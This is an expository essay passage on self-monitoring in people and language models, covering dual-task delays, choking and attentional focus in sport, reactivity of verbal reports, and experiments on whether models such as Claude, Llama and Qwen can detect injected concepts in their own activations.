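If monitoring needs the central stage, it should also interfere with whatever the person does next. Mistakes can test this because they require more monitoring. *Error-induced blindness* (Buzzell, Beatty and colleagues, 2017) found that when the next stimulus comes soon after a response, detecting an error impairs people's processing of that stimulus and makes them less accurate. This fits the bottleneck model if dealing with the error occupies the central stage.

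The psychologist Robert Wirth and colleagues separated errors in an action from errors in its effect. People pressed a key to turn a lamp a requested colour and then had to tell two letters apart. The lamp sometimes turned the wrong colour after a correct keypress, or the right colour after a wrong one. Pressing the wrong key slowed people's responses to the letters, and so did seeing the wrong colour. When both happened, the delays added up.

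Suppose a wrong key causes a delay of 40 milliseconds and a wrong colour causes a delay of 30. When both occur together, we would expect a delay of about 40 milliseconds if the brain deals with them at the same time, and 70 if it deals with them one after the other. Wirth and colleagues found a pattern closer to the second prediction. They suggest that people may monitor their bodies and the effects of their actions independently.

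Results like these might instead occur because a lapse of attention causes the mistake and then continues into the next task. *Interference Control Modulations Over Conscious Perception* provides some evidence against this. People named the colours of words and also tried to detect a faint pattern. After they got a colour wrong, they were worse at detecting a pattern that came next. But when the two tasks ran concurrently, getting the colour wrong made no significant difference to how well they detected the pattern. We would expect a lapse of attention to impair detection then too.

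Even so, a busy central stage can't be the whole explanation, because the effects of an error sometimes last too long. Van der Borght, Schevernels and colleagues (2016), in *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes*, found that an error weakened an early brain response to a stimulus in an unrelated task, whether that task came soon afterwards or later. *People are more error-prone after committing an error* reports that a longer pause between trials reduced the harm, but that accuracy did not recover when people had up to two seconds to respond. An error may surprise or upset a person, which could distract her even after she has worked out what went wrong.

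These experiments also can't measure how much monitoring slows an action that goes well. They compare errors with correct responses, and people presumably monitor both. If checking added 20 milliseconds to every correct response, that delay would be part of people's normal response time, and the comparison would not show it.

### Not noticing the wait

People slowed down by a second task may not know it. Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken to respond. When people did one task, their estimates closely followed their real response times. When they did two tasks close together, their estimates included none of the delay in the second.

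In *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, Marti and colleagues (2010) had people estimate when several events in each trial happened, including when they saw or heard each stimulus and when they responded. The estimates were mostly good, but people were largely unaware that processing of the second stimulus had been delayed while they dealt with the first. Marti and colleagues concluded that people become conscious of a stimulus late if another task is using the central stage of processing.

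The worked example shows how this would hide the delay. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the central stage takes up the sign 350 milliseconds after the tone and the person responds at 600, so her real response time is 550 milliseconds. If she becomes aware of the sign only when the central stage takes it up, her response seems to her to take 250 milliseconds. With a gap of 500 milliseconds, the central stage takes up the sign at 600 and she responds at 850. Her real response time is now 350 milliseconds, but it again seems to her to be 250.

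If this is correct, a monitor that depends on the central stage can't detect how long something has waited to enter that stage. This would make it harder for an agent to find out whether its monitoring was slowing it down.

Bryce and Bratzke doubted this explanation because the task is difficult even as a test of timing. A person has to remember when two stimuli and two responses happened, then turn those times into two overlapping intervals. To see how much this difficulty mattered, they replayed trials from an earlier experiment to 16 new people, who didn't have to respond to anything. These people heard the tone, saw the sign, and felt a vibration in the left or right hand whenever the original participant had responded with that hand. They still got the pattern of intervals wrong, reporting that both intervals became longer as the gap grew.

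Bryce and Bratzke then tried an easier way of reporting. People moved four markers along a line to show when the two stimuli and two responses had occurred. When the gap between the stimuli was short, only the response to the sign was actually slower, by 402 milliseconds. People who watched a replay reported a delay of 260 milliseconds, so they noticed most of it. People who had done the tasks themselves placed the markers as if both responses had been slower, by 151 milliseconds for the tone and 180 for the sign, but neither difference was statistically significant.

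People who only watched could report the delay fairly well, so the difficulty of timing doesn't fully explain why people miss it. However, the markers did not support the idea that people become aware of the sign late. If that were true, people who had done the tasks should have placed the sign too late at short gaps, close to the moment they responded to the tone. But the replay group also overestimated the gap between the tone and the sign, and among people who had done the tasks, the position of the sign was unrelated to the position of their response to the tone.

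Bryce and Bratzke suggest that people may never form a clear representation of the order and timing of events, or may lose it before they report it. They would then have to reconstruct what happened from other clues, such as how difficult the tasks felt. In a 2022 study that also used the timeline, they found that people missed the delay when a sound came before a picture but noticed it when the picture came first. A bottleneck in all conscious perception should hide the delay in both cases, so this result favours the explanation based on memory.

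When people do two tasks, they seem to know roughly how long the whole trial took but not what took up the time. In a later experiment, participants' estimates of how long both tasks had taken together followed the real total fairly well, but they still missed the delay when they judged each task separately.

People can misjudge how much one task slows another, either because they don't notice the delay or because they don't remember it. Someone who feels that checking her sums doesn't slow her down could test this by timing herself on two similar columns of numbers, checking only one.

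## When watching an action changes it

If the woman takes longer to add the column she checks, she still doesn't know why. Checking may have used capacity she needed for adding, or it may have changed how she adds. Perhaps she normally sees at a glance that 7 and 8 make 15, but counts up from 7 when she is watching herself. Extra capacity wouldn't fix that, because she would still be counting.

Kant worried that observing thoughts and feelings disrupts them. Most of the experiments are on sport and typing, where it is easier to measure how well an action went.

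### Taking a practised movement apart

Many psychologists think that beginners have to pay attention to each step of a movement to control it. With practice, the steps merge into a sequence that runs as a unit and needs little attention. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes the psychologist Richard Masters's proposal that attending to the steps again breaks the sequence back into separate parts. In this account, having to start each part individually slows the movement and adds a chance of error at each join between parts.

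For example, a movement with six steps has five joins. If each join takes 50 milliseconds and goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, the movement takes a quarter of a second longer, and about one attempt in ten contains a mistake that the merged sequence would have avoided.

This account makes different predictions from the competition account. If attention were merely scarce, any demanding second task would harm a movement, especially in beginners, who have the least attention to spare. If attention breaks up practised sequences, the harm should depend on what people attend to, and experts should suffer more than beginners, who have no merged sequence to break.

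Beilock and colleagues tested this with 21 students who had played golf for their high school for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. The students putted from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape. In one set of 20 putts, they had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its swing. In another, they listened to tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. The ball stopped an average of 13.7 centimetres from the target when they were listening to tones and 19.4 centimetres when they were attending to the swing. In practice putts with no second task, the average was 15.1 centimetres, which was not reliably different from the result with tones.

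So a second task did no harm by itself, but the two tasks also differed in timing. The golfers said "stop" at the end of every swing, while the target tone came only about once every eight seconds, often while they were still lining up the putt. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, dealt with this by playing a sound during the stroke in both conditions. Golfers judged either the sound's frequency or whether it came nearer the start or the end of that part of the swing. Experts again putted least accurately when they had to attend to the swing.

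The second experiment by Beilock and colleagues compared ten novice football players with ten who had played competitively for 13 years on average. All were right-footed. They dribbled a ball between cones as fast as they could, using only one foot. In one condition, they heard a tone and had to say whether the inside or outside of the foot had just touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever it came up. These are their average times in seconds:

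| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced players, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

When the experienced players used their right foot, attending to it made them 1.8 seconds slower than listening for a word did, but when they used their left, it made them 1.2 seconds faster. While attending to the foot, they were slower with their good foot than with their weak one. The same people followed the same instructions with both feet, so the difference can't be explained by experts finding the question about the foot confusing. The result fits the idea that attention harms a movement only once practice has merged its steps.

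The evidence for novices is weaker. They tended to do better when they attended to the foot, but there were only ten of them, and each average comes from two runs per person. They also did the practice runs first, so some of their improvement over those runs may be due to having practiced more.

### Pressure and practice

Psychologists who study why people fail under pressure draw a similar distinction. In some theories, pressure distracts people from the task, and in others it makes them attend too closely to their own performance. Experiments by DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) suggest that both can happen. Offering people a reward for doing well harmed their learning of categories defined by a simple rule, which depends on working memory, while filming them harmed their learning of categories that are hard to put into words.

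Disruption may also lessen as people get used to being watched. Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr gave golf lessons to 54 people. One group trained normally, one had to listen for words while practising, and one practised in front of a video camera. When Beilock tested them on what they had learned, only the group that had practised on camera did as well as before. If disruption came from a shortage of capacity, the group that practised with a distraction should have been the best prepared. However, the people who practised on camera may just have learned to ignore it, without getting any better at monitoring themselves.

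### Typists who watch their hands

Logan and Crump had found disruption in typing before they showed that what typists report can differ from what their fingers do. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009), they asked skilled typists to type either a whole word or only the letters normally typed with one hand. On a standard keyboard, a typist using only her left hand for "table" would leave out the l.

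The instruction made people much slower and less accurate. This also happened when there was no letter to leave out, so the cause was not just the difficulty of stopping oneself from typing a letter. Typists had no such trouble when colours marked the letters to type, so the cause was not just having to choose some letters over others either.

Logan and Crump explain this with two loops. An outer loop selects the word to type and passes it to an inner loop, which finds the keys and moves the fingers. The outer loop has no information about which hand types which letter. To get that information, it has to monitor what the inner loop does, and it slows the inner loop down so that it can stop a wrong keystroke in time.

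A later experiment supports the claim that typists can't easily access the knowledge that guides their fingers. In it, skilled typists could not identify the positions of many keys on a standard keyboard (Vanderbilt University, 2013).

In the two-loop explanation, unlike in Masters's, the inner loop may still run as a practised sequence, only more slowly so that something else can inspect it. If so, a second monitor that could read the inner loop's commands directly might remove the disruption. Extra processing power wouldn't be enough, because the outer loop can't access those commands.

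### Describing a movement afterwards

Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, found that thinking about a skill after using it can harm later performance. Eighty golfers practised a putt until they hit the target three times in a row. Half of them then spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about how they had done it, while the others rated words unrelated to golf. Then they all putted until they again hit the target three times in a row.

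The more skilled golfers who had described what they did needed about twice as many putts as those who had not. The less skilled golfers did no worse after describing what they did, and if anything did slightly better. With 20 golfers in each combination of skill and task, the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

The doubling in putts could reflect a fairly modest loss of accuracy, because counting the putts needed to get three in a row magnifies the difference. If a golfer succeeds with probability p on each putt, independently of the others, she needs (1 + p + p²)/p³ putts on average. A golfer who succeeds 60 per cent of the time needs about nine putts, and one who succeeds 45 per cent of the time needs about 18.

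The golfers had finished writing before they putted again, so the writing can't have competed with the putting for attention. Flegal and Anderson consider whether the writing broke up the practised sequence, as Masters proposed, or left the golfers paying more attention to the parts they had just described. They also suggest that recalling facts and running practised routines depend on brain systems that inhibit each other. On any of these explanations, reviewing an action afterwards can interfere with the next one, even if it comes too late to affect the action being reviewed.

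### What experts attend to

In *Thought in Action* (2016), the philosopher Barbara Gail Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues that many experts monitor their movements while performing and benefit from it. She rejects the idea that experts do best when they don't think about what they are doing. She objects that the participants in these experiments were usually well below the highest level, and that the experimenters made them attend to things experts would normally ignore. Golfers, for example, don't normally try to detect the exact moment the club stops. A dancer who is used to watching the line of her arm might stumble if she had to report which part of her foot touched the floor first, but this wouldn't show that she should stop watching her arm.

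The psychologists John Toner and Aidan Moran make a related argument in *In Praise of Conscious Awareness* (2014). Athletes who want to keep improving have to notice and change habits that have become inefficient, for example after an injury, and they can't do this if their movements always run without attention. Toner and Moran therefore think experts need to be able to switch between attending to a movement and letting it run.

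The experiments by Beilock and colleagues don't contradict Toner and Moran's argument. An athlete might putt worse this afternoon because she is attending to her swing, and putt better next month because she found out what was wrong with it. A test that compares only this afternoon's putts would miss the later improvement. But Toner and Moran's argument shows only that experts should sometimes monitor their movements in training, not that they should do so in a final.

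Recordings of what golfers say while they play support part of Montero's case. *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers* compared highly skilled golfers with moderately skilled ones. In a practice round, the better players talked about planning on 76 per cent of putts and evaluated what they had done on 88 per cent, compared with 40 and 56 per cent for the moderately skilled players. So the better players weren't thinking less. But players can plan a putt before the swing and evaluate it afterwards, so these figures don't show that they were monitoring the swing itself.

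Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson (2016), in *Cognitive mediation of putting*, found that more and less skilled golfers did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they reported about the mechanics of the movement. If practice removed such thoughts, the more skilled golfers should have reported fewer. Golfers at both levels also reported more thoughts when the putt was harder, which suggests that experts use deliberate thinking when they need it.

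It is also unclear how general the harm is. In *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers*, skilled junior skiers did slalom runs while focusing on turning their ankles, on turning their skis, or on doing their best. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three conditions. An experiment like this could miss a small effect, but skiers focusing on their ankles were attending to their own bodies during a fast, practised movement, which is when Masters's account predicts harm.

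### Attention to the body and to its effects

Many coaches now tell athletes to focus on the effects of a movement rather than on their bodies, so a golfer would think about the club instead of her arms. The usual explanation is that attention to the body interferes with automatic control. If that is right, evidence that the advice works would also be evidence that attending to the body disrupts the movement.

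The evidence that attending outward helps used to look strong. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua et al., 2021) combined 73 studies of performance, with 1,824 participants, and 40 studies of learning, with 1,274. On average, people who attended outward did better than people who attended to their own movements, by 0.26 standard deviations during performance and by 0.58 on later tests of what they had learned.

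*Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same studies and concluded that much of this advantage comes from selective reporting. If journals mostly publish results that favour outward attention, the average published result will be too high. Small studies will exaggerate the advantage most, because only a large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. McKay and colleagues combined 36 statistical models with different assumptions about whether there was an effect and which results were missing, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The estimated advantage fell to 0.01 standard deviations for performance and 0.15 for later tests.

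For performance, the data favoured no average effect over some effect by more than five to one. For later tests, the ratio was only about 1.3 to one. Plausible effects there ranged from −0.17 to 0.74, so a benefit for learning remains possible.

Where people direct their attention can still matter even if the average effect is near zero. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effects on performance vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If these effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third are larger than 0.40 in either direction. Attending to the body may then help about as often as it hurts, but nobody yet knows how to predict which. Some of the variation may also come from flaws in the studies, or from participants who didn't direct their attention as instructed.

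Newer results haven't settled the matter. In a 2025 meta-analysis, *The farther, the better*, people performed 0.59 standard deviations better when they attended to a distant effect of their movement than when they attended to their body. A check found no publication bias, but such checks often miss it when there are only eleven studies. *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that Murphy and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce an earlier result in favour of outward attention in runners.

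In *The positive impacts of external focus of attention on performance* (Daou, Gannon and colleagues, 2026), 60 active people sat against a wall without a chair for as long as they could. They lasted longer when they focused on something outside their bodies. But they also found the task less unpleasant that way, and holding still has no sequence of steps that attention to the body could break up. They may have lasted longer because they were thinking less about their aching legs.

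Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, re-examined the studies McKay and colleagues had used. Every average favoured outward attention before a full correction for bias, but the likely range for a new study's result always included zero. A coach therefore can't assume that advice to focus outward will help a particular athlete, even if it helps on average.

None of this directly refutes Beilock and colleagues, who compared attending to the swing with listening to tones. They did not test attending to the club, which is also a way of monitoring the putt. But their experiments were also small, and selective reporting could have inflated the published evidence for disruption in the same way. It is reasonable to believe that attending to one step of a practised movement sometimes harms it, but how much is uncertain, and attending to the body in general may do no harm.

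### Saying one's thoughts and explaining them

Asking people to monitor or report what they are doing can change how they do it, which psychologists call reactivity. This effect matters for research on thinking because the easiest way to find out what someone is thinking is to ask her. If the question changes her thoughts, her answer describes thoughts she wouldn't otherwise have had.

Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the task silently. Simply saying aloud whatever they were thinking made no detectable difference, on average, to how well people did. Those who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of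 report tended to make people slower.

The woman adding a column might mutter "seven and eight, fifteen, carry one". These words are already part of her thinking, so saying them takes time but needn't change the calculation. If someone asks her why she carries the one, she has to think about place value, which she could otherwise ignore, and may notice that she has been putting the carried digits in the wrong column. If so, her answer is a poor record of how she normally adds, because the question has improved her adding.

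Thinking aloud may be harmless in some physical tasks too. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* found that golfers putted no worse when they said their thoughts aloud, even when they also had to explain those thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that describing a skill harms it.

Explanation doesn't always help, though. Flegal and Anderson review earlier research in which people who described a bank robber's face were worse at recognising it later. In a study of wine drinkers, describing a wine made only those with intermediate experience worse at recognising it. Presumably they could taste more than they had words for, whereas beginners had little skill to lose and experts had a better vocabulary. Logical problems are easier to put into words, and talking about them does no harm and sometimes helps. This suggests that the effect of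 explaining an activity depends on how well words can capture it, rather than on whether it involves movement or thought.

Even a judgement that takes a few seconds can change the thing being judged. In memory experiments, people often study pairs of words and say after each pair how likely they are to remember it. In *A Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of Reactivity to Judgements of Learning* (2018), Kit Double, Damian Birney and Sarah Walker combined studies of whether making these judgements affects memory. They found no reliable effect overall, but people who made the judgements remembered pairs of related words moderately better than people who only studied them. There was no such benefit for unrelated pairs.

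Nicholas Soderstrom and colleagues had suggested a likely reason in 2015. To judge whether she will remember "doctor – nurse", a learner looks for a connection between the words, and finding one strengthens it. She finds no such connection for "doctor – cloud". Judging can also change what people try to do. A learner who notices that some pairs are much harder than others may give up on the hard ones and concentrate on the easy ones, so that she remembers the easy pairs better and the hard pairs worse.

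Monitoring therefore tends to improve an activity when it makes people use information they would otherwise neglect. The novice dribblers may have benefited because they could see how they were touching the ball when they watched the foot. The experienced players already used that information without thinking about it when dribbling with the right foot.

### Whether there is time to reflect

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Schön claimed that skilled professionals often reflect in the midst of action. He knew the objection that thinking about what one is doing interferes with doing it, but thought people exaggerated the danger. He argued that a tennis player can take a moment to plan her next shot and will play better for it if she correctly judges how much time she has. He also defined "the midst of action" broadly, as the period in which the person can still make a difference to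 the situation, which may be minutes for one task and months for another.

Michael Eraut, who studied how professionals learn, objected in *Schön Shock* (1995) that Schön's idea of reflection-in-action groups together very different kinds of thinking. A teacher facing a noisy class has to react at once, mostly by intuition and routine, and has little chance to reflect. Eraut thought Schön's examples came largely from calmer settings, such as an architecture tutor discussing a student's drawings. He argued that a person who has time to stand back like this is reflecting on the action from outside it.

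Schön is right about tasks that have pauses or steps slow enough to reconsider. An architect can question a building's plan while drawing it, because the drawing stays on the table while she thinks. A doctor treating an infection over several days can ask whether the diagnosis was wrong and still change the drug. The golfers in Beilock's laboratory took about ten seconds over each putt, most of it before the swing, so they had time to reconsider the line.

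Eraut is right about the swing itself, a burst of typing, or the first seconds after two pupils start fighting. But besides the lack of time, there is the problem that slowing down to reflect can change the action. A golfer who slowed her swing to reflect on it would be making a different swing from the one she had practised. The teacher, though, can separate the pupils, set the class some reading, and then think about what to do next.

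## What a language model can register about itself while it writes

A language model can't slow down to watch itself the way a golfer can slow her swing. Each forward pass through its layers takes the same number of steps, whether the next token is easy or hard to choose. If the model monitors itself, it has to do so within those steps or by using the results of earlier passes.

### What one pass can read

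Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. Suppose a model with 60 layers is processing one token to choose the next. Layer 41 can read what layer 40 has computed, so a later layer could register what an earlier one is doing. But layer 40 can't read what layer 41 will compute, and no layer comes after layer 60 to read its output.

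Layers also contain attention heads, which look up information from earlier tokens. The software running the model usually stores the intermediate values the heads need. When the model processes the 101st token, the heads in layer 41 can therefore look up what layer 40 computed for the 100th token or any token before it, but the heads in layer 40 can't. Information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, and it gets back to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass reads.

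So a written self-report can at best describe states that have just passed, and the model has to use a record of them, as Minsky thought minds must. This is an inference from how transformers are built, and it doesn't show that any model uses the record, since there may be no attention head that uses the stored values for a self-report.

The design also limits how far a model can reflect without writing anything down. If layer 41 of a 60-layer model registers something about layer 40, a comment on that needs at least one further layer, and so does each comment on a comment. At most 19 such comments fit before the model has to write something. Ryle's endless series of comments can continue only in the text the model writes.

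### Planting a concept

To check a model's self-report, a researcher needs to know what state the model was in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this by planting known states in the model. The experiments used nine versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, the AI company where Lindsey works.

Lindsey found a pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Adding this pattern to the activations at a chosen layer is called concept injection. Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

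A response counted as a success only if the model reported the thought and identified it before mentioning the word, because after that it could have read the word in its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in a sentence where it made no sense, which any reader could have noticed, and then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two versions that did best, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so picking the best combination may have slightly inflated the success rate. But luck can't explain why the model named the right concept in about a fifth of trials and never reported one when none was injected.

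The ability was fragile, though. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. If the injection was too strong, the model tended to write about the injected concept instead of reporting the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models consult their earlier states. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

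Injecting the pattern after the word "bread" did not have this effect. The answer therefore depended on states from before the word, which the model could reach only through stored values. This supports the argument from architecture. It also shows that a false record can mislead a model that checks its intentions this way, much as the typists took the blame for errors that a computer had added to their screens.

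### Thinking of one thing while copying another

Lindsey had a model copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, which was the closest Lindsey came to giving a model two tasks at once. For example, Lindsey might tell the model to write "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", think about aquariums while writing it, and write nothing else. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations on each token of the sentence matched the pattern for aquariums.

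In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer, so it probably had little influence on which token came next.

This is some reason to think the copying didn't suffer, but Lindsey measured only the activations, not how accurately the models copied. The experiment also tested control more than monitoring, since the models didn't have to report anything about themselves. Lindsey accepts that they may have done the task without introspection.

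*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar findings. Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found that when told to think about a concept while copying text, almost every model they tested made that concept easier to detect in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and found the correct number in its activations. But line length is a fact about the text, so a model could track it without registering anything about its own processing.

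Baldelli and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. They used open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download and inspect. After each sentence, the model received a score based on its activations and had to push that score up or down. They computed the score in 42 ways, most of them chosen so that a sentence's wording would give little hint of its score. On their scale, 100 points covered nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences.

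In their first experiment, models wrote a new sentence each round. After 20 rounds, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models had hardly moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen did about as well when the score came from another model's activations. They seem to have learned what kind of sentence scored well, which doesn't require special access to their own internal states.

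In the second experiment, the researchers set the model's reply to the same sentence in every round, so the model could change its score only by processing the sentence differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. In Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the score differed by up to 2 points depending on whether the model was told to raise or lower it.

A few models have a little control over how they process a fixed text. This doesn't show that they monitor themselves, because the score came from outside the models. Similarly, someone who can lower her heart rate while watching a display may be unable to tell how fast her heart is beating once the display is off. Because the models didn't generate the sentences, the experiment also can't show whether the effort would have made them copy less accurately.

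### Reporting which belief is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues studied states that arise while a model reasons about a question. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B misleading information before asking them questions. For example, they told the models that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, according to the Encyclopedia Britannica, and then asked who made it. The models had learned the correct answer, Nissan.

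To measure how strongly each answer was represented, the researchers took the model's internal state at every layer for every token of its reasoning. They inserted each state into a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about" and checked whether the resulting text mentioned the answer. For a piece of reasoning g and an answer b, they defined belief dominance as

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢˡ, b),

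where |g| is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and hᵢˡ is the state at token i and layer l. The function ψ is 1 if inserting that state produces a text that mentions b, and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning is 100 tokens long and the model has 80 layers, there are 8,000 states. If 2,000 of them produce "Nissan", its dominance is 0.25.

The researchers sorted these values into three groups, showed each model 30 examples labelled by group, and asked it to label new ones. The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the answer, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

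Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the labels can be predicted without looking inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on two names from each question, using only the numbers that represent those names before the first layer processes them. For a question about the capital of France with Rome as the false answer, the classifier received only "France" and "Rome". It predicted the correct label 50 to 57 per cent of the time. Familiar names may tend to get different labels from rare ones, in which case a model could learn that pattern from the examples.

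The comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifier learned from about 450 examples and the models from 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to do the task this well, but not that the models used them. Still, if a classifier given only two words from the question can do as well as the model, the model's success is poor evidence that it monitors its own beliefs.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a pattern for the false answer, and the model then predicted a higher dominance for that answer. This seems to show that the prediction depends on the internal state. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that worked out its prediction from the names would show the same change, because the injection would alter how it represented one of the names.

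### An internal change or just something unusual

Concept injection avoids this problem, since the text is the same with and without an injection. However, Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's experiment, something unusual was happening in every trial with an injection. A model might detect that something was unusual without registering that the change was internal.

They therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt opened with a long series of sentences pushing the model towards a concept, such as "You are obsessed with sushi", with no direct change to the activations. When Gemma-3-27B could report only an injection or nothing, it reported an injection on 11 per cent of trials with a real one, 49 per cent of gaslight trials, and none of the trials with neither.

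When models had only two possible answers, "injection" may have been a reasonable description of a prompt written to plant an obsession, so the researchers also let them answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of this task, on trials with a real injection, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection 40 per cent of the time and a manipulated prompt 38 per cent of the time. On gaslight trials, it reported an injection 17 per cent of the time, so its answers contained some information about what had happened. With another wording, it did about as well as guessing.

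The researchers' choice of injection layer may also have made the two kinds of trial harder to tell apart. For each model, they picked the layer at which it detected injections most accurately. In their main experiment, this was layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. A change that early passes through almost the whole model, much as the effect of a word in the prompt does. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model.

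Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection is not enough to prove introspection, but they don't conclude that models lack it. They also accept that a system could register its state without knowing where the state came from. Someone can tell that she is anxious without knowing whether the cause is an exam or too much coffee.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which did even worse. While a model processed a question from a standard test, such as an arithmetic problem, Ferrara altered its activations at one layer, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. On sham trials, Ferrara asked this without altering anything.

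The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a stronger report of a change on a randomly chosen real trial than on a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. A model that always answers yes scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the score was about 0.5007, so the reports were practically useless for telling real trials from sham ones.

Those pairs came from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs in total and found no overall ability either. Gemma-2-9B did somewhat better than chance on its 88 pairs, but other models fell below chance by similar amounts, so its result may have been luck. The comparison could have missed a modest ability in one of the six less thoroughly tested models.

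The models' activations did contain information about whether a run had been altered. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to detect the alteration. At the altered layer, it was right on 46 of 48 new cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 for Mistral-7B. A few layers later, it made no mistakes for either model.

Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report this type of change. The trained copy classified all 200 test trials correctly, half of them with a change that was not used in training. So nothing in the architecture prevents such reports. The ordinary model lacked a working connection between the change and its answer, which training could provide. But the training may have created a simple detector for one kind of change, and the result doesn't show that the model could report on its reasoning in general.

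The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. However, its confidence in this answer was lower when something had changed, and separated real trials from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, when people corrected a veering cursor, their confidence carried information about the movement that was absent from their answers.

### Model, method or definition

Small models can do better at a different task. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the injected token or "none". The researchers took the answer from the model's first output token, so the model had no text of its own to read before answering.

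Qwen3-4B correctly identified the position of the injected concept 54 per cent of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 66 per cent, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. But Llama-3.1-8B also reported a position in more than a third of the trials where nothing was injected. The researchers used only the concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the results would probably be worse for concepts chosen at random.

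Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one. When the researchers gave the gate heads the values they would have had without an injection, the model reported positions less often, even when the router heads had information about the location. This is one way a model can contain information about a change without reporting it.

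The router heads attended mainly to the token after the injection, whose activations already carried a trace of the change, rather than to the injected token itself. When the researchers redirected the heads to a different token, the model's answer tended to change accordingly. The model was therefore using a record of the change, as the argument from architecture would suggest, and a false record could again make its answer wrong.

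Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because three of these studies tested the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. In Zou and colleagues' study, it located injections well above chance. In Singh and colleagues' two-answer task, it reported an injection on 36 per cent of trials with a real one and 33 per cent of gaslight trials. Ferrara found no sign that it could tell real changes from sham ones. Capability may still matter, since the two most capable models Lindsey tested did best.

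Whether a model detects a change seems to depend a lot on the type of change. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size as their concepts, models found the right position less often than chance. Ferrara's changes didn't stand for any concept either, which may be why models failed to report them. Models learn to use concepts during training, but training does little to teach them to recognize random disturbances.

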